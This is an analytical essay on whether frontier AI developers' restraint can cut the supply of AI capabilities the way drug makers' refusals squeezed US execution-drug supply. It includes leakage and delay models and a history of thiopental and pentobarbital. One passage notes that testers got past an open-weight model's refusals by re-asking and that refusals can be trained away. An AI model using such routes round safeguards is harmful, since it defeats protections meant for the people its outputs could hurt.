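# Whether concentrated frontier compute gives AI restraint the chokepoint that drug makers had

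## The question and the terms it needs

Restraint is a supplier's choice not to make, sell or release something it could supply. Its effect depends largely on whether buyers can find another supplier. Makers of the drugs used in lethal injections refused to supply US prisons, and for a time states delayed or stopped executions. When three large technology companies stopped selling face recognition to US police, the police kept buying it from other sellers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes hold back their own products, and at first sight they look more like the drug makers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, reports in *Leading AI companies* that a handful of companies and laboratories build the most powerful AI systems.

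A chokepoint is a stage of supply held by so few parties that their refusal stops the buyer, who can find no adequate substitute in time. Having few sellers is not enough, because customers turned away by one company may go to a competitor or wait until a cheaper product is good enough. The share of withheld supply that others replace is called leakage. For AI, the question is whether restraint by the leading developers reduces the total supply of a capability (something a model can do) or only moves buyers to another supplier or a later date.

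"Adequate" also means different things to different buyers. A model well short of the best may be enough for someone looking for flaws in old office software, but probably not for a trading firm that profits only by outdoing its rivals' models.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, where "general" means that it handles many kinds of task. The definition includes a date because a model can fall behind newer ones without changing. A frontier developer is a firm able to train a frontier model.

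*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such models in stages. The core of a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold what the model has learned. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which perform many calculations at once. The chips sit in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers.

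Post-training makes the pre-trained model useful. Developers train the model further on selected examples, then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that runs. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but much more human labour, and Bengio and colleagues credit it with a growing share of recent gains. The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface to make a product.

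Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers use several makes of chip, so analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak speed, and chips run below that speed in real training.

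Frontier models take so much compute partly because adding compute has reliably improved performance. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs of that size at the same time. OpenAI alone had an estimated 1.7 million at the end of 2025, though roughly half of its compute that year went to inference, which means running finished models for users.

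Even within research spending, the training run that produces a named model accounts for a small share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and models it never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of research compute spending.

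This matters for restraint because a follower might avoid the expense of exploration. A firm that learns from the leader which ideas work can skip many failed experiments, so it should use a larger share of its compute for final runs, as MiniMax apparently did. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are too little evidence to show whether followers generally avoid exploration.

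Compute is concentrated in the sense that few firms can gather enough chips, money and skilled people for one frontier project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of what they use. If a developer that rents its chips decides against a training run, the owner can rent those chips to someone else, including a competitor.

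### Closed and open weights

A model's developer decides who gets its weights. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, either by typing into an app or by having their software send requests, and they never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for releases that also include the training code and data under permissive terms.

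The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards as people find ways round them, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still offers some protection, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. People can sometimes get past refusals without any retraining. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

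A developer also cannot recall the weights, because they are a file that is easy to copy. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which will stop many casual users. But they cannot remove the copies on private machines, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere.

Unlike drugs, model weights are not used up, which favours the buyer. Drug customers must keep reordering, so a manufacturer that has second thoughts can refuse the next order. An AI developer that regrets an open release can decline to publish its next model, but everyone who downloaded the last one keeps it. One open release can therefore undo every other developer's restraint on the same capability, at least for buyers with the hardware to run the model.

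There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can examine the model, poorly funded groups can adapt it to languages and tasks that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

Capabilities can also spread from a model whose weights are private. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer needs enough of the teacher's outputs, but not its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. They also note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads capabilities without directly advancing the frontier.

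### Three kinds of restraint

People use "restraint" for at least three decisions: not training a model, training it but not releasing it, and releasing it only to chosen users. Selling access to a closed model to anyone who pays is none of these, because buyers can use the model's capabilities even though the seller withholds the weights.

Developers' own safety policies already separate some of these decisions. METR, an organisation that studies and tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies had set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development. OpenAI's requirements depend on how dangerous a model is. A model that reaches the level the company calls "High" must have adequate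 safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A firm that decides not to train a model leaves others the least to work with, because there are no weights to steal, no outputs to distil, and no proof for competitors that the capability is achievable. If no other firm was close to the capability, nobody will have it for a while. If two others were about to reach it, the decision changes little and may even free some rented chips for them.

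A model that its developer trains but keeps in-house is different, because the capability exists. The developer can use it, for instance to help build the next model, and outsiders can see little of that use. Someone could also steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. If word gets out, competitors learn that the capability can be achieved, which Denain and Wu count among the things that help followers concentrate their efforts.

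Release to chosen users puts a rationed supply on the market. The developer keeps the controls of a closed model and can cut off a customer. But those users can pass on results, share an account or collect outputs for distillation, so the restriction's effectiveness depends heavily on how well the developer selects and monitors them.

Unlike the other two kinds of restraint, rationing can also give the people who maintain important software early access, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as this kind of preparation time. The capability may still spread to everyone, but by then fewer flaws may be left to exploit. Counting only how many people have access would miss that benefit.

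### A fixed capability and the moving frontier

Whether supply has been cut also depends on what the buyer wants. The buyer may want a fixed capability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, or whatever the best model can do at the time. A firm can keep its lead at the frontier while everything it could do a few years ago becomes widely available.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a small model. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, so that

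*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. Chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. In their example of falling cost, training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

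Suppose a very large company, a mid-sized company and an individual each develop AI on a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to reach the performance level at which some capability X appears, followed by the mid-sized company and eventually the individual. By then X is widespread, but the large company is still ahead because the same efficiency gains have also improved its own models.

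Real markets depart from this sketch in both directions. Large developers raise their budgets faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead. But a small developer does not need to train a model to get X if someone else sells access to a model that has it or publishes the weights.

Counts of models show a similar split. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models in April 2025 trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the year before. For models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. These forecasts classify models by training compute, not capability. If anything,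 they understate how fast a fixed capability spreads, because better algorithms let later models reach it with fewer operations.

The lead itself is worth more in some uses than in others. Pilz and colleagues point to trading and litigation, where the reward goes to whoever does better than an opponent, so a small advantage can be very valuable. Other tasks leave less room for improvement. Once a model finds nearly every flaw of a given class, a stronger one adds little on that task, and buyers who want only that have no reason to pay for the frontier model. Withholding the newest model could then deprive traders of a valuable advantage without affecting those buyers.

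For a fixed capability, much therefore depends on the lag, the time between its first appearance in one group of models, such as closed models, and its appearance in another, such as open-weight ones. A lag can exist even when nobody withholds anything, which distinguishes it from delay, the extra time a buyer waits because of restraint. Restraint also makes the lag harder to measure. If a developer keeps a model in-house for some months before announcing it, measuring the lag from the announcement makes the followers look faster than they were.

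## How to calculate whether withholding cuts supply or shifts it

The effect of restraint depends on two quantities, leakage and delay. The procedure for estimating them is the same for a drug, a camera system or an AI model.

1. Name the capability and the buyer. "Advanced AI" is too vague. "Finding memory errors in old office software, for a criminal group with $50,000 to spend" is narrow enough to check.
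2. Find the share withheld, meaning how much of that buyer's supply the restraining firm would otherwise have provided.
3. List the substitutes. Rival products belong on the list, and so do older versions, human experts and anything the buyer could make.
4. Estimate how fast other suppliers can expand and how soon new ones could enter.
5. Compute the net effect, as leakage if suppliers make the product unit by unit and as a delay if anyone can copy it. Then adjust for how much worse or more expensive the substitute is.

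The share withheld is easy to overstate. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) calculate how much closing an oil field early reduces emissions. They point out that closing an already unprofitable field makes no difference, because its owner would have closed it anyway. Likewise, a software firm withholds nothing when it refuses customers who would not have bought from it.

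People also overstate the availability of substitutes. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, a philosophical paper on arms exports, lists what a government would need to know before it could say that others will replace a sale: how much of which weapons the buyer wants and when, whether other sellers can deliver by then and at what price, and whether those sellers' governments might refuse or revoke the export licences. Knowing that another seller is willing doesn't settle any of these questions.

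### Leakage for an ordinary good

Suppose a market sells *Q* units of a good and one supplier withdraws a small amount, *w*. At the old price, buyers now want more than suppliers offer, so the price rises until the gap closes. Other suppliers fill part of the gap by producing more, and buyers close the rest by buying less. Leakage is the part that other suppliers fill.

Its size depends on three numbers:

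- *s* is the other suppliers' share of the market before the withdrawal.
- *η* (eta) is their supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

If the price rises by a fraction *r*, the other suppliers add *ηsQr* units and buyers give up *εQr* units. Together these must equal the amount withdrawn:

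*w* = *ηsQr* + *εQr*.

Dividing the other suppliers' part by the whole cancels *Q* and *r* and leaves the leakage:

*L* = *ηs* / (*ηs* + *ε*).

Total supply then falls by (1 − *L*)*w*. Prest and colleagues derive the same result for oil in slightly different notation. They write the demand elasticity as a negative number and average the supply elasticity over all producers, using zero for any source that does not respond to price.

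Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price entirely or other suppliers can expand without limit at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible, though some defenders of US oil drilling have claimed that a barrel left in the ground makes no difference because someone else will pump one. They average 21 published estimates of demand elasticity to get 0.33 and nine of supply elasticity to get 0.42, which gives a leakage of 56%. By that estimate, each barrel withdrawn reduces world consumption by a little under half a barrel.

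Three invented cases show how widely the result can vary.

| Case | *s* | *η* | *ε* | *L* | Share withdrawn | Fall in total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole maker | 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Small supplier, rivals expand easily | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% | 1% |
| Half the market leaves, entry is hard | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 0.17 | 50% | about 42% |

When a sole maker cuts its output, no rival exists to replace it. Replacement stays at zero only until a new firm enters, because *s* covers only existing suppliers. When the small supplier withdraws, a price rise of just 2% is enough for its rivals to replace nine-tenths of the lost supply. When half the market withdraws, the remaining firms can barely expand, so most of the withdrawal reduces total supply.

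The last of these results is approximate because the formula is exact only for very small changes, and losing half of supply raises the price a lot. The formula treats the response to a price rise as a straight line, which puts the new price at 1.8 times the old one. If the elasticities instead stay constant as the price climbs, the price rises to about 2.7 times its old level, leakage is about 0.22, and supply falls by 39%. The conclusion still holds, but the second digit of the 0.17 leakage estimate is not reliable.

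Elasticities also depend on how long the market has to adjust. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Supply and demand* explains that oil supply responds little in the short run because companies need time to find new sources and change their methods. Buyers also adapt over time, for example by buying more efficient cars, so leakage need not keep rising. It makes sense to calculate leakage for more than one date.

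The restraining side can sometimes lower leakage deliberately. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) models a coalition of countries that wants the world to burn less fossil fuel. If the coalition extracts less, the price rises and other countries extract more. Harstad proposes that the coalition buy the foreign deposits that are barely worth extracting, or just short of it, and leave them in the ground. These deposits are cheap because their owners expect little profit from them, and a small price rise would otherwise bring them into production. Once the coalition owns them, a small price rise brings out no extra foreign fuel, so *η* and *L* in the formula are both zero for small changes.

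An AI developer copying this approach would pay or persuade the firms closest to matching its withheld model to hold back too. But know-how is harder to buy up than a coal deposit, which stays where it is and has a clear owner who can guard it. The staff of a laboratory that takes the money can leave and start another.

A unit of replacement supply may also do more or less harm than the unit it replaces. Prest and colleagues account for this by giving each source of oil its own emissions per barrel, and the same arithmetic works for other harms. If each withheld unit would have done harm *h* and each replacement does harm *h*′, then withholding one unit changes total harm by −*h* + *h*′*L*, where *L* is the leakage. A replacement that is 11% more harmful cancels the benefit if leakage is 0.9, but it would have to be about six times as harmful if leakage is 0.17.

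Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with varying elasticities and emissions, and withdrawing oil reduced net emissions in almost 99% of them. But barrels of oil differ relatively little in their emissions. Even Canadian oil sands, which are notoriously dirty, emit only about a quarter more than the world average over their life cycle. The difference in harm between a closed model whose developer watches for misuse and an open-weight model that nobody watches could be much larger, so the oil result gives little reason to expect that withholding AI would reduce net harm.

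### Delay for something that copies cheaply

The formula suits goods that cost money to make per unit and that suppliers make more of when the price rises. It doesn't suit AI models, because training one is expensive but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Until a second model has the capability, buyers can't get a substitute quickly at any price, so leakage is close to 0. Once a second model has it, that model can in principle serve everyone the first developer turned away, and leakage jumps to nearly 1.

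Running the substitute still takes chips, so it may be slow or expensive at first if demand is heavy. An open-weight model eases that limit because buyers can run it on any suitable hardware they can find. Leakage will rarely jump all at once, but the jump is sharp enough that knowing its date is more useful than knowing the average leakage.

Leakage starts low and ends high for AI models, but the order is reversed in the Hotelling model of oil extraction. That model assumes owners eventually extract all of a fixed stock. When someone withdraws oil, the higher price leads other owners to pump sooner, but they pump no more in total, so leakage is high at first and falls to zero in the long run. Prest and colleagues reject the model for oil because the evidence for it is weak, but it shows why a leakage figure needs a date.

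Delay is the time between when the buyer could have first got an adequate model without the restraint and when the buyer can first get one with it. Suppose that three closed developers, A, B and C, would release models with some capability in January, March and June, and that an open-weight model with the same capability will come out in October.

| Who holds back | Buyers first get the capability in | Delay |
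|---|---|---|
| A | March | 2 months |
| B | January | none |
| B and C | January | none |
| A and B | June | 5 months |
| A, B and C | October | 9 months |

If one developer holds back alone, the delay lasts until the next unrestrained rival arrives. If all the closed developers hold back, it lasts until the open-weight model arrives. How much one developer adds depends on the others, so B adds three months to the delay if A also holds back and nothing if A does not. A firm in B's position could truthfully say that holding back alone achieves nothing, even though joining A would lengthen the delay.

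The table assumes that withholding does not change anyone else's schedule, but it might. Customers whom A turns away may pay B instead, and B could use the money to release its model sooner. The October model, however, may be delayed if its makers had planned to distil it from A's. Measured lags between closed and open-weight models give a reasonable first estimate of these dates, but they come from a market in which the leaders mostly released their models.

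The value of a delay depends on what people do in the meantime. If a criminal group would have carried out 20 extra attacks a month with the withheld model, a two-month delay prevents 40 attacks, unless the group postpones them until it gets the model. In that case, the delay prevents only the attacks that defenders have learned to block by then. A company that wanted the model for legitimate work loses two months of use.

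Some effect can remain after the delay ends, because the substitute may be worse or cost more. In *'If we don't sell them arms, someone else will' is a myth*, an article from the Stimson Center, a US research institute, Yousif accepts that countries can change arms suppliers but stresses that switching is expensive and sets them back militarily. The loss is easier to quantify for AI. Suppose the withheld model would have completed a task in 80% of attempts at $10 an attempt, and the substitute completes it in 50% at $12. The average cost of a success is then $24 instead of $12.50. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, that increase alone would reduce successful use by about 28%, even though the substitute is available to everyone.

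That calculation works only if the buyer can check the results and try again. For a buyer who gets a single attempt, the chance of success drops from 80% to 50%, and spending more cannot raise it. If the substitute fails at the task every time, the delay continues for that buyer.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppliers often use high leakage as a moral defence. In 2014 Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the gas's origin was rather immaterial because the police could have bought tear gas from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument: a sale does no wrong if the victims would have been just as badly off without it.

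The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One example is a scientist who thinks the country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover notes that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since someone else can always be found for that job too. Still, he finds the argument hard to dismiss for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he broadly does, because consequences give no reason to refuse if the outcome is the same either way.

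Later writers made the comparison with a replacement explicit. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company and gives away most of the salary may leave nobody worse off if a less scrupulous engineer would otherwise have had the job. AI developers can similarly argue that it is better for a careful firm to build a dangerous model than for a careless one to.

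The weak point is the assumption of full replacement. A vacancy in a laboratory goes to one other person who does roughly the same job, whereas an extra seller in a market also lowers the price, so buyers get more than they would have otherwise. Christensen makes this point about weapons, and it means that leakage is below 1. Christensen also argues for the opposite presumption, that a sale probably makes a difference unless there is evidence that it does not, because customers usually choose a supplier for some advantage in price or quality.

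Replacement is complicated even in the job market. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) points out that the person who fills a vacancy leaves another job empty, which a third person then fills, and so on. The true effect is the sum of the effects at every link in this chain. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had helped to popularise the replaceability argument, partially retracted it and advised readers not to conclude that a job has little impact without much more detailed analysis.

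Replaceability arguments also tend to leave out delay. Glover's weapons laboratory can hire the next applicant at once, so refusing the job doesn't delay its work. But if a developer withholds an AI model, others may take months to match it. To show that its restraint would be pointless, the developer has to show both that leakage will eventually be high and that the delay would be negligible. In the invented example above, B could show this if A went ahead, but A could not show it about its own restraint.

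Small contributions raise a separate problem, which Glover illustrates with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same principle, a supplier whose withdrawal would reduce the total by 1% cannot treat that reduction as zero. The principle does not help if others would replace the whole amount.

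When someone else would fully replace what is withheld, Glover's main reply is to look for side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something more useful, can campaign against the research without seeming a hypocrite, and may make it a little less respectable among colleagues. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, falling confidence in a currency drives away buyers, which lowers confidence further. One developer's refusal could start a spiral by making the next refusal easier, or one in the opposite direction if rivals took over its customers and everyone concluded that restraint only loses business. Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other offers might do more good by taking the job.

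Other reasons to refuse do not depend on whether total supply changes. Glover discusses one called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. On this view, it matters who does a thing as well as whether it happens. Glover is wary of the principle because it can amount to keeping one's own hands clean while other people suffer as a result. MacAskill accepts that personal integrity can count against a job but thinks people misjudge what their integrity requires. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it for years to fund Karl Marx, which MacAskill regards as showing great integrity.

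Christensen sketches another such reason, that it is exploitative to profit from people's vulnerability when the sale does nothing to relieve it. The paper's main argument, by contrast, is meant to persuade even people who care only about outcomes. Victims of a regime can reasonably take a sale of weapons to it as a sign that the seller does not care what happens to them. That insult is itself a harm, even if another seller would have stepped in. The argument depends on the victims knowing about the sale, so it is weaker when a criminal quietly rents an AI model that anyone can rent.

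Christensen also separates exporters who would sell only if their sale made no difference from those who would sell regardless. Only the first group can sincerely argue that someone else would sell anyway. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore be ready to hold back whenever it calculates that nobody else could supply the capability soon.

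## Execution drugs: few makers, and buyers who found other routes

In 1977 Jay Chapman, then Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, devised a way to execute prisoners by injecting three drugs in sequence. Sodium thiopental makes the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide paralyses the body and lungs, and potassium chloride stops the heart. Marris explains in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* that no scientific panel developed the method, but most states with the death penalty copied it. By January 2011, 34 of the 35 states that used lethal injection relied on thiopental. Welsh-Huggins reported that month in the Associated Press article *US company stops making key death penalty drug* that Hospira, an Illinois company, was the only maker with approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

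### How the thiopental ran out

For its first year and a half, the thiopental shortage resulted from a manufacturing problem, not restraint. In the summer of 2009, Hospira had to suspend production because its supplier stopped making the active ingredient. Hospira had long opposed the use of its drug in executions and regularly wrote to every state to say so, but it had kept making the drug.

Hospira planned to restart production of thiopental at its factory in Liscate, near Milan. On 22 December 2010 Italy's parliament passed a motion requiring the company to ensure that none of the drug reached prisons. Hospira could not promise that, because it could not control who bought its products, and on 21 January 2011 it gave up thiopental because it feared liability in Italy. Hospitals that still used the drug as an anaesthetic lost it too. Hospira went on making the other two drugs in Chapman's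 sequence, which suggests its own objection to executions would not have been enough to make it give up thiopental.

By then the shortage had delayed or disrupted executions in Arizona, California, Kentucky, Ohio and Oklahoma. Several states turned to British thiopental, some of it from Dream Pharma, a small firm in west London, until the British government banned exports of the drug to the US on 30 November 2010.

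California had ordered 521 grams before the ban, and the drug arrived. The state's protocol called for three grams per execution and three more in reserve, so the order would have covered about 86 executions, minus any used in training. California has executed 13 people since 1976. Prisons need so little of the drug that one shipment can supply a state until the drug expires.

### The refusals spread

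Oklahoma had already switched to pentobarbital, an anaesthetic that vets use to put down cats and dogs. Prisoners' lawyers argued that nobody had shown it would prevent pain, but a federal judge sided with the state. As Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* noted, only one company, Lundbeck, made injectable pentobarbital in the US, so the states were moving from one sole supplier to another.

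Lundbeck's spokeswoman learned from reporters that Oklahoma had almost certainly used the company's product to execute three people. The company objected but said it had no legal means of controlling what buyers did. It wrote to governors and prison departments in 16 states, who ignored the request, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom.

In the summer of 2011 Lundbeck changed how it sold the drug. Until then it had used several distributors, any of which might supply a pharmacy that supplied a prison. Under the new system, which the trade calls drop-shipping, all orders went through one specialty pharmacy programme that refused prisons in states with active death penalties. The Italian abolitionist group that published Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011) reproduced the company's announcement.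 Buyers also had to sign a form about how they would use the drug before receiving it, as PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (2011) reported. (Nembutal is Lundbeck's brand name for pentobarbital.)

Drug makers already shipped about 9% of their products this way, mostly expensive or little-used medicines, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Lundbeck's chief executive acknowledged the method's limits, saying the company could offer no guarantees because it had never sold directly to prisons, as quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*.

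Governments and courts then closed some of the foreign routes. In December 2011 the European Union began to require authorisation for exports of thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs that could be used for executions. In the US, death row prisoners in California, Arizona and Tennessee sued the FDA for letting states import unapproved thiopental. On 23 July 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for the prisoners, holding that the agency's policy of admitting the foreign drug broke the law on drug imports (Justia, *Cook, et al. v. FDA, et al*, 2013). The court could stop new shipments, but it could not make the FDA order states to return what they already had (ABA Journal, *DC Circuit blocks import of lethal injection drug*).

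Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced its own ban on sales for executions in May 2016. The ban covered pancuronium bromide, potassium chloride and midazolam, a sedative that some states had substituted for thiopental. By then, about 25 manufacturers with US approval had blocked such sales. Pfizer had been the last major US source of drugs for the multi-drug method, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*.

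### Why the refusals had force

Several features of this market made it a chokepoint, and having few makers was only one of them.

- Drug approval kept new sellers out. A chemical company could not simply start selling thiopental to American buyers. Even a legal switch to another manufacturer invited lawsuits from prisoners demanding proof that the new product would not cause pain.
- States could not change their execution protocols quickly. In many of them a new drug meant a formal proposal, a period for public comment and a fight in court, which took months or longer. Others could switch by administrative order, and they recovered sooner.
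- Stockpiles expired. Hospira's last batches were due to expire in 2011. In January of that year Texas had four executions scheduled by July and enough thiopental for two. But an expiry date can also hurry a state. In April 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions in eleven days because its midazolam was about to expire, and it carried out four of them.
- Contracts let a manufacturer control buyers that it never dealt with. A distributor that broke Pfizer's rules could face a lawsuit and lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine, a far larger loss than the profit on a few vials.
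- Refusing cost the makers almost nothing. Thiopental accounted for less than a quarter of one percent of Hospira's sales, and executions for only part of that. The British government could ban exports to the US easily because, by its own account, the whole of that trade was for executions.
- Foreign governments stood behind the firms. Italy forced Hospira's decision, and the British and European controls bound every exporter, including any that would happily have sold.

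The US government, by contrast, helped states get execution drugs. In 2009 and 2010 the FDA knowingly let several shipments of thiopental through to prisons, saying it deferred to law enforcement. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to make sure states had enough execution drugs (Lotz 2026, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*).

Because the market was small, a large company lost little revenue by refusing to sell, but a single small seller could meet a state's entire demand.

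### How prisons kept their supply

Changing drugs was the quickest route. By mid-2011 nearly every state with the death penalty was using pentobarbital or planning to. Ohio, which already executed prisoners with a single drug, announced in January 2011 that it would switch to pentobarbital, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Update on Lethal Injection*.

When Lundbeck's controls took hold, states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, for example for a patient allergic to an ingredient in the standard product. Regulators supervise these pharmacies much more lightly than manufacturers. A compounded drug does not need the approval that keeps new manufacturers out, so any willing pharmacist with the right ingredients could become a supplier. By 2016, six states, including Texas, Georgia and Missouri, had settled on a single drug, most often pentobarbital.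 Pfizer did not make pentobarbital, and a Texas prisons spokesman said the company's ban was unlikely to affect executions there.

Other states replaced thiopental with midazolam, and some of these executions went badly. In April 2014 Oklahoma used an untried mixture on Clayton Lockett, who writhed, groaned and convulsed before dying 43 minutes after he was sedated. Another execution went wrong in Arizona that summer. Prisoners spent years challenging midazolam as cruel before the Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's use of it in 2015, by five votes to four.

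Manufacturers could enforce their contracts only if they knew who was supplying the prisons, so states hid the suppliers' names. In an early Oklahoma arrangement, a private pharmacist obtained the pentobarbital and prison officials collected it, apparently for cash, with no receipt and no prescription. Many states later passed laws against naming suppliers. Officials said pharmacists needed protection from attack, but Dale Baich, a lawyer for death row prisoners, said the real purpose was to keep drug companies from learning of the misuse of their products. Whatever the purpose, a distributor that nobody can identify has little reason to fear Pfizer's penalties. The practice is still spreading, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes new efforts in the first half of this year to conceal details of executions.

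Importing worked less well. Nebraska, which had not executed anyone since 1997, bought thiopental from India, but the drug expired in 2012. In 2015 the FDA impounded a shipment that Texas and Arizona had ordered from India, saying the drug had no legal use in the US.

The federal government found its own supply of pentobarbital and executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021, close to half of all US executions in those two years. The suspected supplier is Absolute Standards, a Connecticut firm that makes chemicals for calibrating laboratory equipment. It had 21 employees in 2020 and was not registered with the FDA. If the suspicion is right, a company outside the drug industry supplied the drug after drug makers had refused to provide it for executions.

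A few states stopped depending on drugs. In 2024 Alabama became the first to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas, which kills by displacing oxygen. Louisiana followed in 2025, and South Carolina used a firing squad three times that year.

These methods drew a lot of attention, but states used them rarely and mostly replaced one drug with another. When Marris wrote in early 2011, the country had carried out 1,238 executions since 1976, 1,064 of them by injection. By 14 May 2026 the total was 1,666, with 1,475 by injection, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). (The center is a non-profit research group that criticises how states apply the death penalty but takes no position on the penalty itself.) Of the 428 executions between those dates, 411, or 96%, were by injection, the same share that the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics recorded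 for 1999. Eight of the others were by nitrogen, six by electric chair and three by firing squad.

### What Indiana paid in 2026

A dispute in Indiana shows how the market works now. *Indiana plans to proceed with execution after botched Tennessee attempt* (Smith, 2026) reports that the state planned to execute Jeffrey Weisheit on 5 November 2026 for the murder of two children, but had not acquired any drugs at the start of October. In the Tennessee attempt, on 30 September, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital before the state stopped the execution, nearly two hours after the procedure began.

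Indiana's prison department recorded receiving six 50-millilitre vials of pentobarbital on 29 October and confirmed that it had paid $275,000 for them, or about $46,000 a vial. Weisheit's lawyers said a hospital would have paid $9,000 for the same drugs, which would make the state's price about 30 times the normal one.

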